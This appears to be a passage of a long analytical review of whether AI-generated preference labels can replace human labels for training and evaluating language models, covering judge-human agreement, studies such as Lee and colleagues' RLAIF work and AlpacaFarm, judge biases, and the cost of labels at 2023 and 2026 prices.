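OpenAI's HealthBench (2025) uses an AI grader to decide whether health answers meet each of a set of criteria that physicians wrote. *MeditronFO* (Theimer-Lienhard, El Guedj and colleagues, 2026) used Google's open model Gemma-4-31B as the grader and compared its results with the scores OpenAI had reported for one model, gpt-oss-120b. That comparison does not show how often Gemma agrees with physicians.

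Theimer-Lienhard and colleagues compared Gemma with clinicians on medical preferences, using data from MOOVE, a platform where clinicians write difficult patient cases and compare chatbots' answers. At least two clinicians reviewed each of 1,325 pairs of answers, choosing one answer or a tie. Agreement between two clinicians who reviewed the same pair was low, with a kappa of 0.223. A single clinician matched the most common verdict of the others 58.0% of the time, and Gemma matched it 61.6% of the time. By this measure Gemma predicted clinicians' preferences as well as a single clinician did, but a single clinician predicted them poorly.

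The paper's headline figures are much higher because they cover only the 576 pairs on which all the reviewing clinicians agreed. On those, Gemma matched the clinicians 76.4% of the time, or 86.1% without ties. These pairs were presumably easier, and 402 of them had only two reviewers. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, a much larger commercial model, matched the clinicians on 65.5% of the same pairs, less often than any of the five open models in the test.

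One comparison in the paper makes Gemma look better than it should. The paper describes Gemma's kappa of 0.311 on which answer was safer as close to the 0.306 between clinicians. But the 0.311 comes from 148 pairs on which the clinicians were unanimous, while the 0.306 measures agreement between individual clinicians. Compared with individual clinicians, Gemma's kappa on safety was 0.204. On that basis, Gemma agreed with clinicians less than they agreed with each other on four of the five criteria, including clinical soundness (0.478 against 0.509). It did slightly better than they did only on whether an answer was appropriately confident.

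### Other professional work

For *GDPval*, OpenAI trained a version of GPT-5 to grade work in 44 occupations, from accounting to journalism. Its agreement rate with professionals was about 5 percentage points lower than their rate with one another. Both rates are more lenient than a plain agreement rate because they give half credit when one grader calls a tie and the other picks a winner. A grader that called every comparison a tie would score at least 50%.

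The 5-point gap is an average, and the grader agreed with professionals less when it assessed work from OpenAI's own strongest models. The researchers link this to evidence that models favour their own responses. The same situation often arises in preference labelling, because a company may well use one of its models to judge another. OpenAI also left out 12 of the 220 tasks, including some that the grader could not handle because it had no internet access or could run only one programming language. OpenAI does not consider the grader a full substitute for professionals.

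The human standard can change when the same people discuss their labels. Chowdhury, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Automatic multimodal UX improvement recommendations from LLM agent user simulations*, asked three people, whom they describe as experts, whether 43 suggested improvements to commercial websites would be useful. The three were PhD students who study how to evaluate language models and had two to four years' experience in engineering teams, which is relevant but not equivalent to a career in user experience. Their agreement (kappa) was 0.38 when they worked independently and about 0.72 after a debate in which they changed nine labels.

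The paper uses the raters' agreement after debate, an average kappa of 0.724 between two raters, as the human ceiling. GPT-5.4 had a kappa of 0.48 with the majority and GPT-5.5 had 0.591, which are 67% and 82% of that ceiling. Both models would have beaten the raters' agreement of 0.38 when they rated independently. I don't think either comparison is right. Debated labels are no longer independent, so agreement between them exaggerates how well one expert could predict another. But a majority is easier to match than an individual, which makes the AI judges look good against 0.38. With only 43 items, even the difference between the two models could be due to chance.

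GPT-5.4 also approved too many suggestions at first, including 43% of those the experts had rejected. Adding one sentence that told it to be conservative raised its kappa from 0.40 to 0.48. If the researchers wrote that sentence after seeing these results, 0.48 may be slightly too high.

*BriefMe* (2025) reports that an AI judge was better than legal experts at scoring legal writing. The benchmark tests how well models summarise and complete arguments in legal briefs. After the experts and the AI judge scored the models' writing, one of the paper's authors, who had a relevant background, rated the quality of each score. For summaries, the AI's scores averaged 4.6 out of 5 in these ratings, while the averages for individual experts ranged from 2.4 to 4.2. For completed arguments, the AI averaged 4.9 and individual experts 3.1 to 4.3.

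However, a reviewer may approve a score that they would not have given themselves. In *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines*, human graders found 96% of the AI's grading acceptable or mainly acceptable, but only 40% of its scores were within ten percentage points of theirs. The AI judge in *BriefMe* also wrote a justification for each score, which may have made its scores more convincing. The *BriefMe* result depends on one reviewer, who helped create the benchmark, so it is much weaker evidence than a blind comparison by several lawyers.

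### Questions with a right answer

When a question has a checkable answer, researchers can measure whether a judge is right without deciding whose opinion to use. According to *AJ-Bench* (2026), early tests of AI judges mostly measured agreement with people and put more weight on style than on correctness. Researchers later built benchmarks to fix this. LLMBar tests whether a judge can tell which of two responses follows an instruction, and JudgeBench tests whether it can tell which reasons correctly.

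Bavaresco and colleagues tested GPT-4o on two sets of instruction-following pairs from LLMBar. Its kappa values correspond to roughly 92% correct on the ordinary pairs and 79% on the misleading ones, in which the wrong response was designed to look appealing. GPT-4o was therefore a good judge of instruction-following in 2024, but its error rate was more than twice as high on the misleading pairs.

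It did far worse on *JudgeBench* (2024), a set of 350 pairs of responses to hard questions about knowledge, reasoning, maths and coding. The labels mark the objectively correct response, and each judge sees every pair in both orders. The review *From LLM Reasoning to Autonomous AI Agents* (2025) reports that strong models such as GPT-4o often did only slightly better than guessing, and that reward models chose correctly 59 to 64% of the time. Fine-tuning improved a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, by 14%.

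Leading models in 2026 can solve far harder maths and coding problems than GPT-4o could, so its score is a poor guide to how well they would judge such answers. The results still matter for the early claims about AI labels, because they show that a judge could match human opinion on chat responses while being barely able to tell correct reasoning from incorrect.

Krumdick and colleagues examined the cause in *No Free Labels* (2025). They collected 1,200 model responses, including answers to new finance questions, and had people label them for correctness. According to OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis*, a summary of the paper, AI judges did poorly on questions they could not answer themselves. Giving them a good answer written by a person greatly improved their agreement with the human labels and reduced their preference for their own responses.

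The bread example shows how this could happen. A judge that doesn't know why bread goes stale has to choose by other signs, such as length, confidence or tone. If its prompt includes the correct explanation, it only has to check which response matches. The same would be true of a crowdworker, so mistakes on hard questions aren't specific to AI. But the finding means that a judge's record on easy questions isn't a guide to how well it will do on questions it can't answer itself.

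Recent AI judges do well when they have clear standards to check against. In *Why Calibrated BM25 Filtering Barely Reduced Context on LongMemEval* (2026), two people checked an automated grader's marking of a model's answers, and the grader agreed with each of them about as often as they agreed with each other. On a random sample of nearly 100 answers, the grader agreed with one person 92.9% of the time and with the other 90.6%, while the two people agreed with each other 92.7% of the time. On a larger set that also included specially selected answers, the grader agreed with them 86.6% and 87.9% of the time, and they agreed with each other 85.8% of the time.

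It is harder for an AI to reach that level when people make almost no mistakes. The criteria in *MKA* cover facts such as calculated values and required fields, and all three human raters gave the same verdict on 99.7% of them. Kappa was 0.996 among the people and 0.911 between the AI grader and the people. Differences in taste can't explain much of that gap. If the people were right, nearly all of the AI's disagreements with them were mistakes.

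## Did models trained on AI labels turn out as good as models trained on human labels?

People liked chat models trained on AI labels about as much as models trained on human labels in one direct comparison, and slightly less in another. Very few other studies have changed only the source of the labels and then asked people to judge the finished models.

*Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022), the first project to train a chat model on AI labels, didn't compare it with a model trained on human labels. Researchers at Anthropic wrote a list of principles, the "constitution", had a model revise its own answers to fit them, and fine-tuned the model on the revised answers. According to Liu, Shi and Sun, the model then wrote two responses to each prompt and an AI judge picked one. These AI labels covered only harmlessness, and people labeled helpfulness. The final model did better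 than one trained with supervised fine-tuning alone, but the AI labels, the human labels, the revisions or all three could have caused the improvement.

### One model, two sets of labels

Lee and colleagues designed their study to fill this gap. They took pairs of responses that people had already labelled: about 92,000 pairs of summaries from OpenAI, and over 40,000 pairs each for helpfulness and harmlessness from Anthropic. They had PaLM 2 Large label the same pairs. They then trained one reward model on each set of labels and used each reward model to train a copy of the smallest PaLM 2, with the same prompts and reinforcement learning settings.

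Three human evaluators per item then ranked the responses from both policies and the SFT baseline, with no ties allowed. For harmlessness, where many responses were equally safe, they instead marked each response as harmless or harmful.

| Measure | AI labels | Human labels |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries, win rate over the SFT baseline | 71% | 73% |
| The same, corrected for length | 59% | 61% |
| Helpfulness, win rate over the SFT baseline | 63% | 64% |
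| The same, corrected for length | 61% | 61% |
| Harmless responses (SFT baseline: 64%) | 88% | 76% |
| The same, corrected for length | 91% | 78% |

In direct comparisons, the evaluators preferred the policy trained on AI labels to the one trained on human labels 50% of the time for summaries and 52% for helpfulness. None of the differences between AI and human labels on these two tasks was statistically significant. But the study used only about 2,000 prompts for human evaluation, spread over several comparisons, so it could easily have missed a true difference of a few points.

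Length explains much of the improvement on summaries. Summaries from both trained policies averaged just over 160 characters, compared with 132 for the SFT baseline. The researchers used a statistical model that predicts the winner from the ratio of the two lengths to estimate the win rate for summaries of equal length. This correction lowered each policy's win rate by 12 points, which was more than half of its lead over the baseline. Because both fell by the same amount, the correction barely affects the comparison between AI and human labels. On a fourth dataset, Stanford Human Preferences, neither kind of label produced a meaningful improvement after correcting for length.

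The study's clearest difference is the 12-point lead for AI labels on harmlessness, but this measure rewards caution. A model that refused every request would score close to 100%, and the evaluators didn't rate whether responses were useful for this task. The human labels for harmlessness may also have been unusually weak, because Anthropic collected them using vague instructions and forced choices.

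The two training procedures also differed in ways other than who chose the labels. Each AI label gave a probability for each response, such as 55% and 45%, while each human label recorded only which response was preferred, so an AI label carried more information. The researchers had picked the AI judge's prompts by checking which produced labels that agreed best with human labels, so the AI labels depended on some human labelling. For summaries, the two reward models started from different versions of PaLM 2 because each kind of label worked better with a different version.

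An AI judge also helped choose the final policies. From each training run, the researchers shortlisted four versions that scored well with the reward model. They then used a language model to estimate how often each version beat the SFT baseline, and read a dozen examples themselves. This may have favoured policies that an AI judge would rate highly, although the researchers used the same process for both kinds of policy. None of these differences looks big enough to account for the result, but together they could hide or create a gap of a few points.

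The researchers also read summaries from both policies and found that many were similar. The policy trained on human labels sometimes invented plausible details, such as giving an author's age as 20 when the post didn't mention it. The policy trained on AI labels sometimes wrote run-on sentences or ended with a question the author hadn't asked. When people ranked summaries of 70 posts for accuracy, coverage and coherence without knowing which policy had written them, the difference in scores was not statistically significant.

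PaLM 2 Large is much bigger than the policy it helped train. To test whether AI labels work only when the judge is the stronger model, Lee and colleagues repeated the summary experiment with a judge the same size as the policy. Evaluators preferred the resulting policy to the SFT baseline 68% of the time, compared with 71% for the policy trained with the large judge. After correction for length, both figures were 59%.

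In another experiment, the judge scored each response from 1 to 10 during training, so the method needed no preference labels or reward model. For helpfulness, the judge was exactly the same model as the initial policy. Evaluators still preferred the trained policy to the original 66% of the time, so the model had improved using only its own judgments. This matters for a company training its most capable model, because the company has no stronger model to use as a judge.

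All of these results come from general conversations and summaries of Reddit posts. Lee and colleagues don't extend them to medicine, law or employment, where they think carefully trained human experts should remain the gold standard.

### Less accurate reward models, equally good policies

The reward models trained on AI labels predicted people's choices less accurately than those trained on human labels on all three tasks, but they produced policies that were as good or better.

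| Task | Accuracy of the reward model trained on human labels | Accuracy of the reward model trained on AI labels |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries | 79.3% | 74.2% |
| Helpfulness | 76.0% | 67.8% |
| Harmlessness | 72.1% | 69.7% |

Part of the explanation is that the test favoured human labels. The human labels used for training and testing came from the same datasets, so the reward model trained on human labels had learned the habits of the people whose choices it had to predict. In the InstructGPT project, this advantage was about 3 points. A different group of people judged Google's final policies, so knowing the particular tastes of OpenAI's or Anthropic's annotators would have helped less.

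The test also counts every mistake equally, although some mistakes harm training more than others. A reward model loses as much accuracy for misranking two almost equally good answers about stale bread as for preferring nonsense to a correct explanation. The first mistake does little harm, because the policy would be about as good whichever answer it learned to write, but the second could ruin the policy. A reward model that is less accurate overall can therefore still train a good policy.

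A small experiment by Lee and colleagues suggests that a reward model's accuracy can be an unreliable guide to the quality of the policy trained with it. They had an AI judge label summaries once with a simple prompt and once with a detailed prompt that asked it to reason first. The reward model trained on the simple prompt's labels was more accurate, at 77.9% compared with 74.2%. But evaluators preferred the policy from the detailed prompt's labels 59% of the time, or 55% after correction for length. The experiment compared only two policies, so this result could be due to chance variation in training.

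A larger experiment, in *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (Ivison, Wang and colleagues, 2024), supports the same conclusion. The paper used four reward models to train the same policy, TÜLU 2, an open model with 13 billion parameters. The training used proximal policy optimization (PPO), a common reinforcement learning algorithm. The paper compared each reward model's score on RewardBench, a test of how often a reward model scores the better of two responses higher, with the resulting policy's average score on 11 benchmarks.

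| Reward model | RewardBench score | Policy's average score |
|---|---|---|
| 13 billion parameters, one dataset | 61.0 | 62.2 |
| 13 billion parameters, mixed datasets | 79.8 | 61.6 |
| 70 billion parameters, one dataset | 73.6 | 62.8 |
| 70 billion parameters, mixed datasets | 73.9 | 61.8 |

The reward model with the highest RewardBench score produced the weakest policy. The policies' averages are so close that their order may mean little, but a 19-point improvement in the reward model's score didn't lead to a similar improvement in the policy.

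Research on simulated robots is partly comparable. Metcalf, Sarabia and colleagues (2024), in *Can You Rely on Synthetic Labellers in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning?*, trained a simulated two-legged figure to stand, walk and run. For each pair of movements, 50 people chose the better one and the researchers used the most common answer. They also generated labels with a formula that scores how well the figure performs the task, without using a language model. They concluded that human and automatic labels don't need to agree closely to produce similar policies.

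That conclusion holds only for the first part of training. Until the last round of labels, the two kinds of policy performed almost identically on all three tasks. Afterwards, the policies trained on automatic labels performed better, with the widest gap on standing, the task where human and automatic labels had agreed least. On that task, the policy trained on automatic labels reached 96% of the best achievable performance, and the one trained on human labels reached 61%. The comparison also favored automatic labels, because the formula that produced them was also used to measure final performance.

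### AlpacaFarm's test with crowdworkers

AlpacaFarm found a less favourable result for AI labels than Google's study did. Dubois and colleagues fine-tuned LLaMA 7B, a small open model, and had it write pairs of responses to about 10,000 instructions. Crowdworkers and AI judges labelled these pairs, and the researchers used PPO to train policies on each set of labels. Crowdworkers then compared each policy's responses to 805 new instructions with responses from Davinci003, an older OpenAI model.

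| Policy | Win rate over Davinci003 |
|---|---|
| Trained on human labels | 55% |
| Trained on labels from a single GPT-4 judge | 50% |
| SFT baseline | 44% |
| Trained on deliberately noisy AI labels | 43% |

Training on GPT-4 labels improved the baseline by 6 points, while training on human labels improved it by 11. The 5-point gap is about twice its standard error, so it's probably real, but its size is uncertain.

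The crowdworkers who judged the AlpacaFarm policies came from the same small panel that had labelled the training data. This gave the policy trained on human labels an advantage, since it had learned what these particular people liked, including their fondness for long answers. The evaluators in Google's study had no such connection to the training labels. This may explain some of the difference between the two studies' results, but the studies also used different judges, policies and amounts of data. To find out whether it does, someone would have to repeat the AlpacaFarm test with new evaluators.

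Human labels did better even though they were much less consistent than GPT-4's. Dubois and colleagues measured how often a label differed from the majority of three other labels from the same source. This happened 10% of the time for GPT-4, 35% for people and 43% for the noisy AI labels, which is not far from chance. About 10,000 labels this noisy weren't enough to improve the policy beyond its starting point.

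The researchers had added the noise to reproduce a problem called over-optimization, in which the reward model's scores keep rising while the responses get worse. With human labels and human evaluators, the win rate rose and then fell as training went on. The same happened with noisy AI labels and AI evaluators. When a single GPT-4 judge both supplied the labels and evaluated the policies, the win rate didn't fall.

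This could mean that GPT-4's consistent labels produced a better reward model, which left the policy fewer mistakes to exploit. The researchers favour this kind of explanation, and found that randomly flipping labels caused most of the over-optimization in their simulation. If they are right, consistency is a real advantage of AI labels.

But because GPT-4 was the evaluator, the experiment couldn't detect mistakes that came from GPT-4's own bias. It could detect mistakes that came from noisy labels, since the evaluator was less noisy. If GPT-4 slightly favours answers with lists, for example, the reward model learns this preference, the policy writes more and more lists, and GPT-4 keeps rating them highly, though people might have begun to dislike the answers long before. Crowdworkers evaluated only one finished policy, so the 50% win rate doesn't show whether more training would have made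 people like the policy less.

The GPT-4 experiment was also misleading about which method worked better. In it, best-of-1024, which means drawing 1,024 responses and keeping the one the reward model scores highest, appeared much better than PPO. With human labels and human evaluators, PPO had the higher win rate, at 55.1% compared with 50.7% for best-of-1024.

### A strong judge and a weak teacher

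Many open chat models of 2023 improved substantially after training on labels from GPT-4. Sharma, Keh and colleagues (2024) argue in *A Critical Evaluation of AI Feedback for Aligning Large Language Models* that most of this improvement came from making up for poor example answers in the earlier supervised fine-tuning, so it was weaker evidence for the usefulness of AI labels than it seemed. Those answers usually came from GPT-3.5, a weaker model than the GPT-4 that supplied the labels.

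To test this, the researchers trained several open base models, including Llama, Mistral and Yi, in two ways using the same prompts. In the usual procedure, a model learned from GPT-3.5's answers to 10% of the prompts and from GPT-4's preference labels on the other 90%. In the alternative, the model learned to imitate GPT-4's answers to all the prompts, without any preference labels.

When GPT-3.5 wrote the answers used for supervised fine-tuning, further training on GPT-4's labels raised the win rate by more than 10 points for nearly every base model. But fine-tuning on GPT-4's answers alone worked at least as well. When GPT-4 wrote the answers as well as the labels, training on the labels added little or nothing to supervised fine-tuning. The same pattern held with Claude in place of GPT-4.

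This is partly because a judge can only choose among the responses it sees. If a policy never writes that starch recrystallises as bread goes stale, no label will reward it for saying so, but one good example answer would supply the fact. Sharma and colleagues illustrated this with a simulation in which a student model chose among 100 possible actions. The student's choices started around the 40th percentile for quality and the teacher's around the 80th. Preference labels improved the student, but it did much better by copying the teacher.

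The study includes no policies trained on human labels, so it doesn't show that human labels would have done better than GPT-4's. The researchers warn against applying the result to RLHF. They note that people judge answers more easily than they write them, so human preferences can add something that human examples lack. The gap between writing good answers and recognising them is smaller for a language model.

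GPT-4 judged the final models with the same prompt it had used to label the training data. This should have favoured the models trained on its labels, so the finding that they did no better than the imitators is more convincing. But GPT-4 may also favour answers that resemble its own, as Dubois and colleagues found with their AI judges, and the imitators had learned to write such answers, which makes the finding less convincing. No people judged these models, so it isn't clear which effect was larger.

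Some of Google's results fit this account. The SFT baseline for summaries was trained on Reddit users' summaries, and evaluators preferred the summaries from the policy trained on AI labels to the Reddit users' own 79% of the time. The Reddit users were weak teachers, so the AI labels had plenty of room to improve the model. However, a weak teacher can't fully explain the results of the helpfulness experiment in which the judge and the starting policy were the same model.

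### Comparing datasets instead of labels

Most developers choose between existing datasets, and AI-labelled datasets have often looked better than human-labelled ones. Ivison and colleagues used DPO to train a separate TÜLU 2 model on each of 14 preference datasets. The SFT baseline averaged 56.8 on their benchmarks. The best AI-labelled dataset, UltraFeedback, raised this to 61.0, while the best human-labelled one, Anthropic's, raised it to 58.1.

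These datasets differ in their prompts and responses as well as their labels, so the 3-point lead can't be credited to GPT-4's labelling alone. Dataset size doesn't explain the lead either, since a model trained on Anthropic's dataset scored 57.8 when the dataset was cut to about 61,000 pairs, the same number as UltraFeedback. At around 10,000 pairs, though, AI labels had no visible advantage over good human ones. Models trained on three UltraFeedback subsets of that size scored 57.3 to 58.1, and one trained on HelpSteer's roughly 9,300 human-labelled pairs scored 58.0.

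The scoring method HelpSteer and UltraFeedback share may matter more than who did the labelling. In both, annotators scored qualities such as helpfulness separately, and the researchers averaged the scores to decide which response was better. Averaging UltraFeedback's separate scores, instead of using its single overall score, raised the policy's result from 60.3 to 61.0. HelpSteer did about as well as Anthropic's full dataset, which is 17 times larger and records only an overall choice.

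Results also varied widely among the human-labelled datasets. Training on votes from Chatbot Arena in 2024 cut the model's safety score from 91.8 to 58.1 and its overall average to 51.5. Ivison and colleagues suggest that the site's visitors generally preferred more toxic responses. AI labels therefore look far better than human labels when compared only with these votes, but the difference looks much smaller when they are compared with HelpSteer.

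The study comes closest to isolating the label source when it uses two datasets from AlpacaFarm. The policy trained on human labels scored 56.2 and the one trained on GPT-4's labels scored 56.9. Neither is a real improvement on the baseline of 56.8, and the GPT-4 dataset had twice as many pairs, so the result is not evidence for or against AI labels.

Ivison and colleagues relied on automatic benchmarks. Many of these, such as maths problems and programming tasks, have checkable answers, so the scores don't depend on taste. But AI models helped score the two categories that improved most, instruction following and truthfulness. Part of the instruction-following score came from AlpacaEval, which uses an AI judge, and classifiers based on GPT models identified the true answers in the truthfulness tests.

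### Later comparisons

A newer study, *Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), varies the labels more directly. It built reward models from a mixture of human and AI labels and tested the effect of changing how the labels were made. It reports that human annotation, AI annotation guided by human examples, and detailed labelling rules all mattered.

That finding concerns reward models, and Ivison and colleagues showed that a better reward model can make little difference to the final policy. Liu and colleagues themselves warn that gains on RewardBench often fail to carry over to other tests. Their human labels also weren't purely human, since annotators could consult search engines and AI assistants provided they made the final decision themselves.

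*Low-Resource Preference Adaptation of LLMs via Activation-Based Label Propagation* (2026) used human evaluators to test another kind of AI label, produced by a probe instead of a model prompted for a verdict. A probe is a small classifier that takes a language model's internal activity as input. The researchers trained policies on Anthropic's response pairs with either the probe's labels or all 50,000 original human labels.

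The outcome depended on the training method. With IPO, a relative of DPO, evaluators preferred the policy trained on the probe's labels to the one trained on human labels 76.2% of the time. With DPO, training on the probe's labels worked less well than training on human labels, though clearly better than training on random labels. The paper attributes the weaker DPO result to DPO's greater sensitivity to noisy labels. The human evaluation was small, so the exact win rate is uncertain. A comparison that uses only one algorithm isn't enough to rank the two sources of labels if changing the algorithm can reverse the result.

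| Study | Source of AI labels | Was the judge stronger than the policy? | Same prompts and responses for both kinds of label? | Who judged the policies? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lee and colleagues | PaLM 2 | Yes in the main test, no in a follow-up | Yes | People |
| Dubois and colleagues | GPT-4 | Yes | Yes | Crowdworkers from the labelling panel |
| Sharma and colleagues | GPT-4 or Claude | Yes | No human labels | The AI judge that made the labels |
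| Ivison and colleagues | GPT-4 for the best dataset | Yes | No | Benchmarks, some with AI judges |
| *Low-Resource Preference Adaptation* | A probe | Not a prompted judge | Yes | People |

### When an AI judge marks the result

*Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE* (2025) points out that training consistently passes an AI labeller's flaws on to the policy. An AI judge with the same flaws, such as the labeller itself, can then score them as improvements.

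Suppose that training on AI labels makes a policy's answers better on 10 prompts out of 100, longer but no better on another 30, and no different on the remaining 60. People who don't care about length prefer the new policy on the first 10 prompts and split evenly on the other 90, which gives a win rate of 55%. A judge that favours long answers prefers the new policy on 40 prompts and splits evenly on 60, which gives 70%. If that judge also supplied the training labels, its labels probably caused the extra length.

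AlpacaFarm also found an improvement that appeared only in the AI judges' evaluations. Training on noisy AI labels raised the policy's win rate from 36.7% to 46.8% when AI judges evaluated it, but the rate went from 44% to 43% when crowdworkers did.

Switching to a different AI evaluator may not remove the circularity, because it can share the first one's biases. Human evaluation can also be circular. In AlpacaFarm, crowdworkers judged a policy trained on labels from their own panel. But if the product is for people, satisfying a bias that users share with the human evaluators at least gives users something they like.

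AI judges can give a trained model a higher win rate than people do without exaggerating its improvement, because people may declare more ties. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) compared a policy before and after reinforcement learning. By majority vote, four AI judges preferred the trained policy on 63.3% of prompts, while human annotators preferred it on only 50.7%. But people also declared many more ties, and preferred the original policy on 8.7% of prompts, compared with 13.3% for the AI judges. Leaving out ties, the trained policy won at similar rates, 85% with people and 83% with AI judges.

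AI judges can also rank training methods well. Dubois and colleagues ranked 11 models once with AI judges and once with people, and the two rankings were almost identical, with a rank correlation of 0.98. The methods they trained themselves used AI labels for the AI ranking and human labels for the human ranking. Any bias in the AI judges therefore helped all the methods trained on AI labels and had little effect on their order. But when an AI judge compares a model trained on AI labels with one trained on human labels, the same bias helps only the first, and the judge may pick the wrong winner.

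## How much cheaper were AI labels?

Researchers estimated that, at 2023 prices, human labels cost 12 to 50 times as much as AI labels. The prices of cheap language models have since fallen so far that the same calculation now puts human labels at thousands of times the cost of AI labels. These ratios leave out the human labels a developer needs to check the AI's work, and those make up most of the total cost once AI labels cost almost nothing.

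### A ratio of twelve

Lee and colleagues estimated that AI labels for summaries were more than ten times cheaper than human ones. Their prompt averaged 830 tokens, including the instructions, the post and both summaries, and the judge's explanation averaged 61. GPT-4 then cost $0.03 per 1,000 input tokens, which the model reads, and $0.06 per 1,000 output tokens, which it writes. The researchers queried every pair in both orders, so one label cost

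2 × (830 × $0.03 + 61 × $0.06) / 1,000 ≈ $0.057

For the human price they used Google Cloud's annotation service, which charged $90 to $129 per 1,000 units of 50 words, or about $0.11 per unit. A post and its two summaries averaged 304 words:

304 / 50 × $0.11 ≈ $0.67

At these prices, a human label costs about 12 times as much as an AI label, but neither price is what the study's labels cost. PaLM 2 produced the AI labels, but the researchers used GPT-4's prices. The human labels came from existing datasets, and the $0.67 is based on a list price for classifying text, which may take a different amount of work from comparing two summaries.

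The calculation also seems to leave out part of the reading cost. The judge read the prompt twice for each order, once to explain and once to choose. Including both readings raises the AI price to about $0.11 and lowers the ratio to 6. A judge that writes its explanation and verdict in a single response avoids the second charge.

Lee and colleagues say they left out the cost of training annotators, the difference in price between experts and crowdworkers, and the cost of setting up AI labelling.

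### Three ratios from one project

Dubois and colleagues give three ratios for AlpacaFarm.

| What they compared | People | AI judges | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 labels for evaluating policies | $300 | $12 | 25 |
| 1,000 labels for training policies | $300 | $6 | 50 |
| One whole experiment | $3,150 | $70 | 45 |

The same 13 AI judges produced both kinds of label, but half of the training labels were random. The researchers used these random labels to flip a quarter of the judges' choices, since a random label matches the judge's choice half the time. They therefore had to pay for only half as many queries. The ratio of 50 is the least useful to a developer because it applies to these noisy labels, which failed to improve AlpacaFarm's policy when crowdworkers evaluated it.

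The paper's abstract gives the ratio of 45 as the saving on comparisons, but it matches the figures for a whole experiment, which needed 10,000 training labels and 805 evaluation labels. At the prices in the table, AI labels would cost $60 for training and about $10 for evaluation, which gives the $70. Crowdworkers' labels would cost $3,000 and $242, together slightly more than the published total.

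That leaves AlpacaFarm's ratio of 25 as the best estimate for labels that all come from a judge. AlpacaFarm paid people less than half Google's price per label, but its AI labels were nearly five times cheaper, so its ratio is twice Google's. Its AI labels were cheaper partly because only five of its 13 judges used GPT-4. It also put up to five pairs into one GPT-4 query, so the pairs shared the cost of the solved examples, and showed each pair in one random order instead of both. Dividing AlpacaFarm's human price by Google's AI price gives a ratio of 5, and dividing Google's human price by AlpacaFarm's AI price gives 56.

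The price of a human label depends mostly on how long it takes. AlpacaFarm paid workers $0.25 per pair, and Amazon's fee probably accounts for the other 5 cents. The researchers aimed for $15 an hour, assuming that a comparison took up to a minute. Workers earned a median of $21 an hour, which implies about 43 seconds per pair. In *GDPval*, experts took more than an hour on average to compare two pieces of professional work. Even at $21 an hour, one such label would cost over $21, and specialists usually charge more, so a cost ratio based on crowdworkers doesn't apply to such work.

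### The same label at 2026 prices

Most developers have their programs query a commercial model through an API and pay per million tokens. OpenAI charges $0.10 for input and $0.50 for output with GPT-6 Luna, its cheapest GPT-6 model. Anthropic charges $8 and $40 for its most capable generally available model, according to the product page *Claude Fable 5.2*. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra costs the same, according to *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models* (Rojas, 2026). In 2023, GPT-4 cost $30 and $60.

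| Judge | One label for a pair of summaries | Ratio to Google's $0.67 | Ratio to AlpacaFarm's $0.30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 in 2023 | $0.057 | 12 | 5 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 or GPT-6.2 Astra | $0.018 | 37 | 17 |
| GPT-6 Luna | $0.00023 | about 3,000 | about 1,300 |

These figures use the token counts from Lee and colleagues' calculation, although models split text into tokens differently. They also use 2023 prices for human labels. If a human label now costs twice as much, every 2026 ratio doubles.

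Developers can pay even less by using OpenAI's half-price processing for work that can wait. With Fable 5.2, rereading text stored from an earlier query costs $0.20 per million tokens instead of $8, which makes long instructions and solved examples much cheaper to reuse.

A cheaper model saves money only if its labels are good enough to use. The smallest version of PaLM 2 agreed with people far less often than the largest did, but the gap between cheap and expensive models may be narrower now. In *DSArena*, GPT-5.6 Luna agreed with users about as often as the more expensive Claude Sonnet 5.5.

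Ratios like these go out of date within months. Axios' *OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 prices* (2026) reports that in July OpenAI cut the price of GPT-5.6 Luna by roughly 80%, to $0.20 per million input tokens and $1.20 per million output tokens. This lowered the cost of a summary label from about $0.0024 to $0.0005, so Google's human price went from about 280 times the AI cost to 1,400 times. GPT-6 Luna, released in September (Franzen, *OpenAI releases GPT-6 Sol and Luna models*, 2026), halved the AI cost of a label.

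### Long answers and long reasoning

The summaries in Lee and colleagues' study were a sentence or two long, and the judge's explanations were not much longer. Modern chat answers can run to several pages, and a judge may reason at length before choosing. Companies generally charge for this reasoning as output tokens, which cost more than input tokens. Google's output price for Gemini 2.5 Flash, as copied in *Gemini Developer API Pricing*, includes "thinking tokens".

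The table gives the price of one label, assuming that the instructions and question take up 500 tokens and each of the two answers takes up 1,500. The price covers showing the judge the pair in both orders.

| Text and reasoning per query | GPT-6 Luna | Claude Fable 5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Short summaries, 61 tokens of explanation | $0.0002 | $0.018 |
| Long answers, 61 tokens of explanation | $0.0008 | $0.061 |
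| Long answers, 3,000 tokens of reasoning | $0.0037 | $0.30 |
| Long answers, 20,000 tokens of reasoning | $0.021 | $1.66 |

With 3,000 tokens of reasoning, a label from Fable 5.2 costs as much as one from an AlpacaFarm crowdworker, but the crowdworkers judged much shorter answers. The two answers in this estimate would total about 2,250 words, which a person reading 240 words a minute would need over nine minutes to read. Having a person label them would cost about $3.30 at AlpacaFarm's median pay, or $5 at Google's old rate per word. Compared with that, Fable 5.2 would be more than ten times cheaper with 3,000 tokens of reasoning, but only two to three times cheaper with 20,000. GPT-6 Luna would still be more than a hundred times cheaper than a person in either case.

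Reasoning can cost far more than this. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the documentation for an earlier flagship model, lists five levels of reasoning effort and a limit of 128,000 output tokens. At $50 per million tokens, a query that reached the limit would cost $6.40 for output alone, and a label based on both orders would cost $12.80. A developer should check whether more reasoning improves the labels before paying for it.

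### What the ratios leave out

A developer has to choose a prompt for the AI judge and check that the judge agrees with people. Lee and colleagues chose their prompts using 3,000 to 4,000 human-labelled pairs per task. Those labels already existed, but a developer without any would have to buy them.

The next table estimates the cost of labelling the study's 92,000 pairs of summaries. The estimate includes 3,500 human labels at $0.67 each and a test of 11 prompts on those pairs, and it assumes every prompt costs the same to run. Human labels for all 92,000 pairs would cost about $61,600.

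| Cost | GPT-4 in 2023 | Claude Fable 5.2 | GPT-6 Luna |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI labels for 92,000 pairs | $5,240 | $1,670 | $21 |
| Testing 11 prompts | $2,190 | $700 | $9 |
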